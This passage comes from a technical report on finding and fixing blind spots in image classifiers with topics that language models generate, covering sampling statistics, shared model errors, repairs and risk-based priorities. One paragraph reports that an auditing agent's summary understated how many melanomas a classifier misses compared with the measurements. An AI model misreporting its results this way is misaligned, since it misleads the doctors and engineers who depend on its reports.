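All of this evidence comes from jokes, metaphors, products and the like, so it may not apply to test topics such as unusual places to see a bicycle. A tester can easily check by running a prompt twice and counting how many topics on the second list are new.

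### Failures that are hard to describe

Generated topics have to be short descriptions, which work well for objects and places but less well for faults in the picture itself. Kim and colleagues had this problem with ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with artificial damage. Their method produced the keyword "snow" for photographs with artificial snow, but "window" for those with artificial frost, because they looked as if taken through a frozen window. A tester who took "window" literally would collect pictures of, say, bicycles near windows and probably find nothing wrong.

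A keyword can also name the setting but leave out what makes the images hard to classify. When Kim and colleagues compared two classifiers, the weaker one made mistakes on pictures with the keyword "supermarket". Kim and colleagues attributed this to complex scenes with many objects. A search for supermarkets would find some such scenes but miss a crowded garage or a messy kitchen.

A language model can name some problems that the rest of the procedure can't handle, such as camera faults. The model might well suggest "bicycle photographed with dead pixels on the sensor". An image search relies on a picture's overall content and is unlikely to pick out a few dead pixels. A text-to-image generator may draw a broken camera next to a bicycle.

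The best solution is to damage real photographs with a short program instead of describing the damage in words. A tester can take 200 labelled photographs of bicycles, add dead pixels, noise or blur at several strengths, and see when the detector starts to fail. The labels remain correct as long as a person can still see the bicycle. The language model then supplies the list of faults to simulate.

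#### Medical and satellite images

Kim and colleagues warn that captioning models trained on web pages may not write informative descriptions of specialised images, such as medical or satellite images. Models that score how well words and images match may also be unreliable on these images. A tester in such a field could therefore have an excellent list of topics but no reliable way to find images for them.

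Some relevant differences may not be visible. Guimard and colleagues point out that a classifier for medical scans may do worse on images from one type of hospital or imaging device. A language model can suggest hospital type and imaging device as topics, but nobody can search for them by appearance. The researchers propose using the information stored with each image instead. If the files record the scanner's manufacturer, a tester can compare failure rates between manufacturers without an image search.

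#### Failures that nobody has written about

A language model's general knowledge comes mostly from text, so it is likely to miss weaknesses that nobody has written about, such as errors caused by a reflection that appears on one factory's conveyor belt every afternoon. The SAIA agent, which can run its own experiments, also did worse when a detector's dependency went against common associations.

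However, language models can suggest topics that researchers have neglected. In *Exploring Fairness across Fine-Grained Attributes in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao and Yamasaki (2025) used GPT-4o to suggest features that might bias a model's judgement, based on captions of everyday photographs. Most earlier research had looked at attributes like race and gender. GPT-4o suggested many others, such as air quality, building materials and the style of a room.

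Zhao and Yamasaki then generated pairs of pictures that were meant to differ only in one of these features, and asked vision-language models an unrelated question about them. For one pair, the models judged how much the residents of a house cared about the environment, and their answers changed with the style of the furniture. OpenAI's o1 gave consistent answers for 66% of the demographic features, but only 48% of the geographic and environmental ones. Other differences between the generated pictures could account for some of the inconsistency, but the list did include features that researchers don't usually test.

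The tester has to supply knowledge that exists in only one workplace. Repair logs, complaints and operators' notes can go into the prompt. The topics then draw on more than general knowledge and may include details specific to that workplace, such as its conveyor belt.

### Errors that the tools share

The procedure can involve four or five models. One writes topics, another finds or draws pictures, another checks them, and the target model gives the answers. Many of these models learned from similar material on the internet. If they share a weakness, every step can miss the same blind spot.

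Different image models make some of the same mistakes. Guo found 204 correctly labelled ImageNet photographs, each with a single labelled object, that all 66 classifiers got wrong. If the classifiers' errors were independent, this would be practically impossible, even with each classifier wrong half the time. Some of these photographs may be hard for any system, but a tester who relies on one image model to check another could still miss the errors.

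Suppose the detector and a second model that checks the test pictures share a weakness. Out of 100 valid pictures of bicycles half buried in snow, the detector misses the bicycle in 30, and the second model wrongly rejects 20 because it fails to detect the bicycle.

- If the checker's errors have nothing to do with the detector's, it rejects about 6 of the 30 missed bicycles. That leaves 24 misses in 80 pictures, and the failure rate is still 30%.
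- If 15 of the 20 rejected pictures are ones that the detector also missed, only 15 misses remain in 80 pictures. The failure rate appears to be 19%.

If the baseline is 10%, the second result would fall just short of a ten-point threshold, and the tester would drop a real blind spot.

#### What the experiments show

One model often does several of these jobs. In their ImageNet experiment, Kim and colleagues used CLIP as the target model and also to score the keywords describing its mistakes. Their captioning model, ClipCap, is also built on CLIP. If CLIP wrongly detects a flower in a picture, the error could affect all three steps.

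Two findings give some support to Kim and colleagues' results. On other target models, they replaced CLIP with three alternative scoring models, and the most important keywords still ranked highest. Their best-known ImageNet finding is that CLIP mistakes ants on flowers for bees, and ResNet-50 made a similar mistake with flies on flowers in Wiles and colleagues' tests.

In Zhao and Yamasaki's study, GPT-4o proposed the features, wrote the questions and the descriptions for the pictures, and judged whether two sets of answers differed. It was also one of the five models tested, and it had the lowest consistency in four out of five categories, even though it had written and marked the test itself.

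This is some evidence that the tests a model writes aren't automatically easier for that model. But it doesn't cover the features that GPT-4o never proposed, where a shared weakness would do the most damage. GPT-4o won't write a test for a condition it doesn't identify as important, so failures under that condition won't lower its score.

#### Reducing the risk

Using models from different companies for different jobs should help, but their similar training limits how much. Having people check a random sample is more reliable, if the sample includes pictures the checker rejected. In the example above, a person who looked at the 20 rejected pictures would find a bicycle in every one. The detector missed 15 of those 20 (75%) but only 15 of the 80 accepted pictures (19%). This large difference shows that the detector and the checker tend to fail on the same pictures.

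People with firsthand experience of a subject can check the generated list for missing topics. A cyclist, a mechanic and a traffic officer will each have seen bicycles in situations that rarely appear in image captions.

### Estimating the total from two lists

A tester can roughly estimate how many topics are still missing by counting how many topics two lists share. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, then count how many fish in the next catch have marks.

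Suppose one language model gives 40 valid topics, a second gives 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The first list contains 20 of the second list's 50 topics, or 40%. If the second list is a fair sample of all the valid topics, the first list should also contain about 40% of the total. Since it has 40 topics, the total is about 100:

estimated total = (topics on list 1 × topics on list 2) / topics on both = (40 × 50) / 20 = 100

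The two lists together contain 40 + 50 − 20 = 70 different topics, so about 30 of an estimated 100 are missing. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the total could range from about 76 to 121 by chance.

#### Why similar models make the estimate too low

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a topic more likely to be on the other. Two similar models break this assumption because they tend to suggest the same topics. Suppose there are really 200 valid topics. Two unrelated lists of 40 and 50 would share about 10, and the formula would correctly give 200. If the lists share 20 because the models are alike, the formula gives 100, and the tester believes that 30 topics are missing from both lists when the real number is 130.

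This can happen even if the two models are unrelated, because some topics are more obvious than others. Suppose 50 of the 200 topics are obvious, and each model has a 60% chance of listing each one. The other 150 are obscure, with a 10% chance each. Both lists will then have about 45 topics and share about 19 or 20, nearly all of them obvious. The formula gives about 104, again roughly half the real total. Most of the missing topics are obscure, and those are the ones a tester is least likely to think of without help.

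Other problems push the estimate up. If strict matching of wording finds only 10 of the 20 shared topics, the formula gives 200 instead of 100. Lists that specialise in different things also raise the estimate. A list about weather and one about look-alikes may share no topics, and then the formula gives no answer. Such specialisation is a concern when comparing knowledge-driven with data-driven topics, which overlapped by only 14% in GH-ESD.

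The tester also has to decide how detailed a topic should be. "Bicycle in snow" can be one topic or twenty, depending on how much snow there is and which parts of the bicycle it covers. Both lists need the same level of detail, and a person should decide which topics match. With those precautions, an estimate from two similar language models is best treated as a minimum. Replacing one list with topics from people who use the system every day should bring the estimate closer to the real total.

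To estimate the number of blind spots, the tester should count only topics that a retest on fresh images has confirmed. If 12 topics on the first list and 10 on the second are confirmed as blind spots, and 6 of these appear on both lists, the formula gives an estimate of 20. The tester has found 16 of them, so at least 4 are probably still missing.

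## What can a team do with the results, and what does a clean result show?

A team that has confirmed a blind spot can often fix it by training on a few hundred more pictures. But a successful fix doesn't prove that the team understands the failure, and finding no failures on a topic is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

### Repairing a classifier with 600 pictures

Gao and colleagues tried to fix the weaknesses that AdaVision had exposed in ViT-H/14. They fine-tuned the classifier, or briefly continued its training, on 600 images, 20 from each of their 30 topics. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on 600 images from plain searches such as "an image of a banana". The table shows accuracy in percent.

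| Test images | Before | After plain images | After AdaVision images |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images of the 30 topics, from LAION-5B | 72.6 | 82.5 | 91.2 |
| New images of the 30 topics, from Google | 76.7 | 82.9 | 90.6 |
| Contrasting topics | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.9 |
| ImageNet, all labels | 88.4 | 88.5 | 88.4 |
| The same six labels in five other collections | 78.0 | 82.1 | 84.0 |

Gao and colleagues used contrasting topics to check that training hadn't improved accuracy on one topic by causing errors on another. ViT-H/14 often labelled a banana on a kitchen worktop "microwave". Training could have taught it to answer "banana" for every kitchen, which would have raised its score on that topic but made it mislabel microwaves. Accuracy didn't fall on the 19 contrasting topics tested, which included microwaves in kitchens and witches with cauldrons.

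Plain images alone produced 9.9 of the 18.6 points gained on the LAION-5B pictures, so more than half of the improvement didn't require knowledge of the blind spots. The other 8.7 points are a better measure of what the topics contributed. That is still a large gain, because it halved the remaining failures, from 17.5% to 8.8%.

### What a successful repair proves

The repair shows that ViT-H/14 could learn to handle these pictures from a small number of examples, and that the improvement carries over to new pictures, including pictures from another source. It doesn't show that the topics describe the causes of the failures.

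In the same experiment, Gao and colleagues left 12 difficult topics for the same labels out of the training, such as curling brooms on ice and lace sandals. Accuracy on these rose from 61.0% to 74.7% after training on the other difficult topics, compared with 65.6% after training on plain images. Pictures of a broom in a closet apparently help a classifier recognize brooms on ice. This is good for the team, but it means that accuracy on a topic can improve after training on pictures of something else. To find out whether its topic matters, a team could train another copy of the classifier on equally difficult pictures from a different topic and see whether that works just as well.

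Zhang and colleagues repaired a bicycle detector, Faster R-CNN, after GH-ESD had confirmed "bicycle partially occluded by a person" as a blind spot. They scored the training pictures in COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, by how well the bicycles fitted this description. Then they fine-tuned the detector, giving extra weight to the pictures that fitted best.

They measured the results by *mean average precision*. A detector gives each box it draws a confidence score, and accepting less confident boxes raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and a perfect detector scores 100. COCO's usual scoring takes the mean over ten thresholds for how much a box must overlap the true one, from 50% to 95%.

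| Bicycle detector | Mean average precision | Mean average recall |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 27.2 | 39.3 |
| Fine-tuned on all bicycle pictures | 28.6 | 41.1 |
| Fine-tuned with extra weight on the blind spot | 33.6 | 47.1 |

The gain is impressive, but the scores cover all bicycles, so they don't show how much better the detector became at finding partly hidden ones. Zhang and colleagues might also have seen a gain if they had put the extra weight on any difficult bicycles. In a similar experiment on Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group reached 90.4% with repairs based on GH-ESD's topics and 89.8% with repairs based on Domino's. That 0.6-point gap is smaller than the variation between runs, which was about two points, so the method of finding the blind spot hardly mattered there.

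Yuan, Walker and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven computer vision engineers for *VibE* and found that they seldom check a suspected cause before they change the model, the data or the scoring. Checking takes a lot of work, and one engineer described spending one to two hours picking out images by hand. *EvalRx* (2026) describes an automated system that requires a check before any repair. The system first chooses a test that could prove an explanation for the failure wrong, then runs the test, and tries repairs only for explanations that the evidence supports.

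### What do zero failures show?

Suppose a detector finds the bicycle in all 50 valid pictures of bicycles at night. A detector that misses 3% of such bicycles would still have a 22% chance of getting 50 in a row right. The usual upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.058

At 95% confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. Dividing 3 by the number of images gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember.

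| Valid images, no failures | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Fifty images without a failure are good evidence against a large blind spot. If the true failure rate were 11%, ten points above a baseline of 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be only 0.3%. The evidence is weaker against smaller failure rates such as 6%, which might still be unacceptable for stop signs.

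Requiring zero failures in a larger sample would reject many good detectors. Suppose a team will accept a failure rate of up to 1% and expects its detector to manage 0.5%. Such a detector would get through 300 images without a failure only 22% of the time. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a formula for the number of images that limits both kinds of mistake:

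n ≥ (z₁ √(p(1 − p)) + z₂ √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)²

Here p is the expected failure rate and p₀ is the highest acceptable one. The values z₁ and z₂ set the risks of rejecting a good detector and accepting a bad one, and both are 1.645 for a 5% risk. In this example the team needs about 3,100 images, and the detector can still pass if it fails on a few of them.

The limits also assume that every picture shows the condition. If only 43% do, as in C2B's Bing results for objects, only about 21 of 50 pictures test the condition, and a clean result is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 13%. In a long list, some topics will also look clean by luck. If 100 topics all had a failure rate of 5%, about eight would show no failures in 50 images each.

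A clean result applies only to the topic and the version of the target model that the team tested. If nobody proposed bicycles on car roof racks as a topic, clean results on 200 other topics provide no information about how the model handles them. Comparing two lists of topics can give a rough minimum for how many topics are missing, but not how often the model fails on them.

### Which blind spots should a team fix first?

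A language model's list doesn't include how often each condition occurs in use or how much harm an error would do. A team needs both to decide which errors to fix, because fixes take a lot of work. The engineers in Yuan and colleagues' study often had to ask other teams to collect or label data, without knowing whether the new data would help.

Wiesbrock uses the standard definition of risk as severity multiplied by probability. Applied to a blind spot, this becomes:

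expected harm = share of cases with the condition × failure rate × harm per failure

The numbers in the next table are invented. Harm is on a scale from 1 to 10, and the last column is the harm score times the number of misses.

| Topic | Share of bicycles | Failure rate | Misses per 100,000 bicycles | Harm per miss | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly hidden by a parked car | 8% | 6% | 480 | 8 | 3,840 |
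| Ridden at night without lights | 2% | 15% | 300 | 10 | 3,000 |
| Parked and half buried in snow | 0.2% | 55% | 110 | 1 | 110 |
| On a frozen lake | 0.001% | 60% | 0.6 | 5 | 3 |

Sorting these topics by failure rate would reverse their order. The half-buried bicycle has a very high failure rate, but it has no rider, and a car is unlikely to hit it.

The frequencies should come from the place where people will use the system, for example from weather records or a random sample of the system's own camera images. Photographs from the web are a poor source, since people tend to photograph unusual scenes. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) investigates whether a vision-language model can label the conditions in each image, which could make counting less work. The harm estimates have to come from people who know what happens after an error.

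The overall score also depends on how often each kind of image appears in the test set. Wiesbrock describes a classifier that correctly classifies 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. It scores 94% on a test set with 900 cats and 100 dogs, and 86% if the numbers are reversed. With Germany's actual ratio of about four cats to three dogs, it scores 90.7%. A team can't simply combine the scores for its generated topics like this, because the topics overlap and leave gaps. For example, an image of a bicycle that is both partly hidden and in the dark would count twice.

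A team shouldn't base every decision on frequency, though. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a railway system may miss at most one in 100 million people on the tracks. If the two groups were the same size, a system that missed one in 10 billion light-skinned people and one in 50 million dark-skinned people would roughly meet this limit on average, but it would miss dark-skinned people 200 times as often. Wiesbrock concludes that the system has to meet the limit for each group separately.

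### Fixing the dimensions in advance

Safety engineers often start with a written description of where and when a system has to work, called its *operational design domain*. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes an approach for automated driving that begins with this description, identifies conditions that could affect the system's performance, and derives test scenarios from them.

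Gannamaneni and colleagues use such a description to set the test dimensions before they look at any errors. For pedestrians, the dimensions include age, gender, skin colour, clothing colour, blur and how much of the person is hidden. CLIP labels most of these for each pedestrian, and a search program looks for high failure rates among single values and pairs of values. Nine dimensions with two values each give 162 single values and pairs to search. People check 60 pictures for each value to estimate how often CLIP's labels are wrong, and the program adjusts the failure rates accordingly.

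This adjustment can greatly change the estimated failure rate. In a test on celebrity photographs, a classifier failed to recognise a person only 5.6% of the time overall, but 69% of the time for women wearing hats. The estimate for that group was 38% using CLIP's labels alone and 61% after the adjustment. On a driving dataset, one weak group, which made up 14% of the pedestrians that Gannamaneni and colleagues included, had an adjusted failure rate of 22%, about 16 points above the average.

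The method's main advantage is that it checks every listed value and pair for which the dataset has enough examples. The results also use the terms of the safety description, so developers know what kind of pictures to collect. However, the method can't find a weakness outside the listed dimensions, and Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge that the list may be incomplete. They looked only at missed pedestrians, because searching for false alarms would require a description of nearly everything else that could appear in the scene. They also left out small pedestrians, partly because neither CLIP nor people can label them reliably.

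Generated topics can extend the list of dimensions. "Pedestrian behind an open umbrella" would add a value to the dimension for how much of the person is hidden. "Pedestrian reflected in a shop window" needs a new dimension, and once the team adds it, the search will also combine reflections with night and rain. Asking the language model for pedestrian look-alikes helps with false alarms, which the fixed dimensions don't cover.

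Wiesbrock suggests dividing the conditions more finely until the failure rate is probably the same for all pictures in a category. If a detector misses most bicycles with snow on them but few clean bicycles on snowy streets, "snow" should be split into two values.

The written description also helps a team decide which failures matter. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a car built for Europe. A rare European traffic sign is within the car's operating conditions, even if the sign detector has seen too few examples to learn it. A Chinese sign is outside them, so the team can ignore that failure unless it wants to sell the car in China.

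### Driving and medical tests in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have begun to use language models to choose conditions for safety tests. In *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, Hüger (2026) asked GPT-5.5 what could make a car's software miss pedestrians. A manual review then cut the list to six conditions that simple programs could detect, such as low light and people partly hidden by vehicles. A condition involving crosswalks was dropped because the programs couldn't identify it reliably.

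Each condition received a weight based on its severity, frequency, difficulty for the detector, and the risk that good average results make people trust the system too much. Hüger then picked the 200 highest-scoring images out of 1,000. Of these, 98.5% contained a missed pedestrian in one of the listed conditions, compared with 34.0% of a random sample.

Most of that difference comes from the way Hüger counted. Images outside the listed conditions couldn't count, and only 366 of the 1,000 images had a risk score above zero. A random sample would therefore score about 37% on average even if the detector missed someone in every eligible image. The detector was also very weak. It missed 95.5% of the pedestrians in the random sample and 87.3% in the high-risk one, so the experiment doesn't show that the listed conditions are harder.

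The coverage report in Hüger's method is more useful. The 1,000 images included only two at night and three with glare, and the method requires a warning next to any result that depends on so few images. Even if the system made no errors on the two night images, its failure rate at night could still be 78%.

*An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) presents ModelAuditor, an agent that tests medical image classifiers. The user describes where doctors will use the classifier, and two copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet debate which of 22 image changes are likely there. A program then applies changes such as different lighting or compression and measures how they affect the classifier.

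In one test, a classifier caught 59% of melanomas, but only 47% after modest changes in brightness. The agent's summary said the classifier would miss every third melanoma, but at 47% it would miss more than half. A team should check such summaries against the measurements.

Kuhn and Buettner also retrained classifiers on images with the changes that the agent recommended. They report that this recovered 15–25% of the performance lost on images from other hospitals or equipment. A fresh copy of the agent then judged one retrained classifier to be consistent, but this is weak evidence because the classifier had just been trained on the same kinds of changes. Its improvement on images from a hospital that had supplied no training data is stronger evidence. Kuhn and Buettner recommend monitoring classifiers in use, since simulated changes can never cover everything.

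Written descriptions are especially weak in medicine because hospital records can omit the cause of a failure, as with the chest drains. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) raises the same problem for properties of the image signal itself, and adds that error clustering can miss these too because embeddings often suppress the irregularities that cause the failure. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) adapts error clustering to chest X-rays by combining images with other kinds of data.

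### A combined procedure

Nobody seems to have tested the following sequence as a whole, but each step deals with a weakness that the experiments have exposed.

1. People who know the system write down its conditions of use, with a rough frequency and harm for each. Language models leave out many known weaknesses and don't supply these figures.
2. A language model proposes topics for each dimension separately, then look-alikes, then anything that fits none of the dimensions. A person removes topics that restate the label or leave out the object, and adds new dimensions where needed.
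3. If the target model makes enough errors on existing labelled pictures, the team clusters them and has a person describe each cluster. This can reveal oddities of the team's own data, and people describe clusters better than automatic captions do.
4. A person chooses which topics to test, mainly by how common and harmful failures would be. Adding some topics at random is a check on that judgement.
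5. The team looks at ten valid pictures per topic and discards the off-topic ones by eye. With a baseline failure rate near 10%, it flags topics with at least three failures.
6. The team retests each flagged topic on 50 fresh pictures from a search that doesn't favour failures, using a threshold it set beforehand. This removes most false alarms. For 200 topics, of which 20 need a retest, steps 5 and 6 take about 3,000 pictures, or four hours at five seconds each.
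7. For blind spots that are worth fixing, the team edits the suspected cause into photographs that the target model gets right. It also makes an equally large edit that shouldn't matter.
8. The team retrains one copy of the target model on the blind spot and another on the same number of ordinary pictures. It compares them on new pictures of the topic, pictures from another source, contrasting topics and the usual test set.
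9. The team reports every topic it tested, including the clean ones, with the number of valid pictures and the highest failure rate they allow. It also lists the conditions for which it found too few pictures. After release, it adds failures from everyday use to the description in step 1 and tests again.
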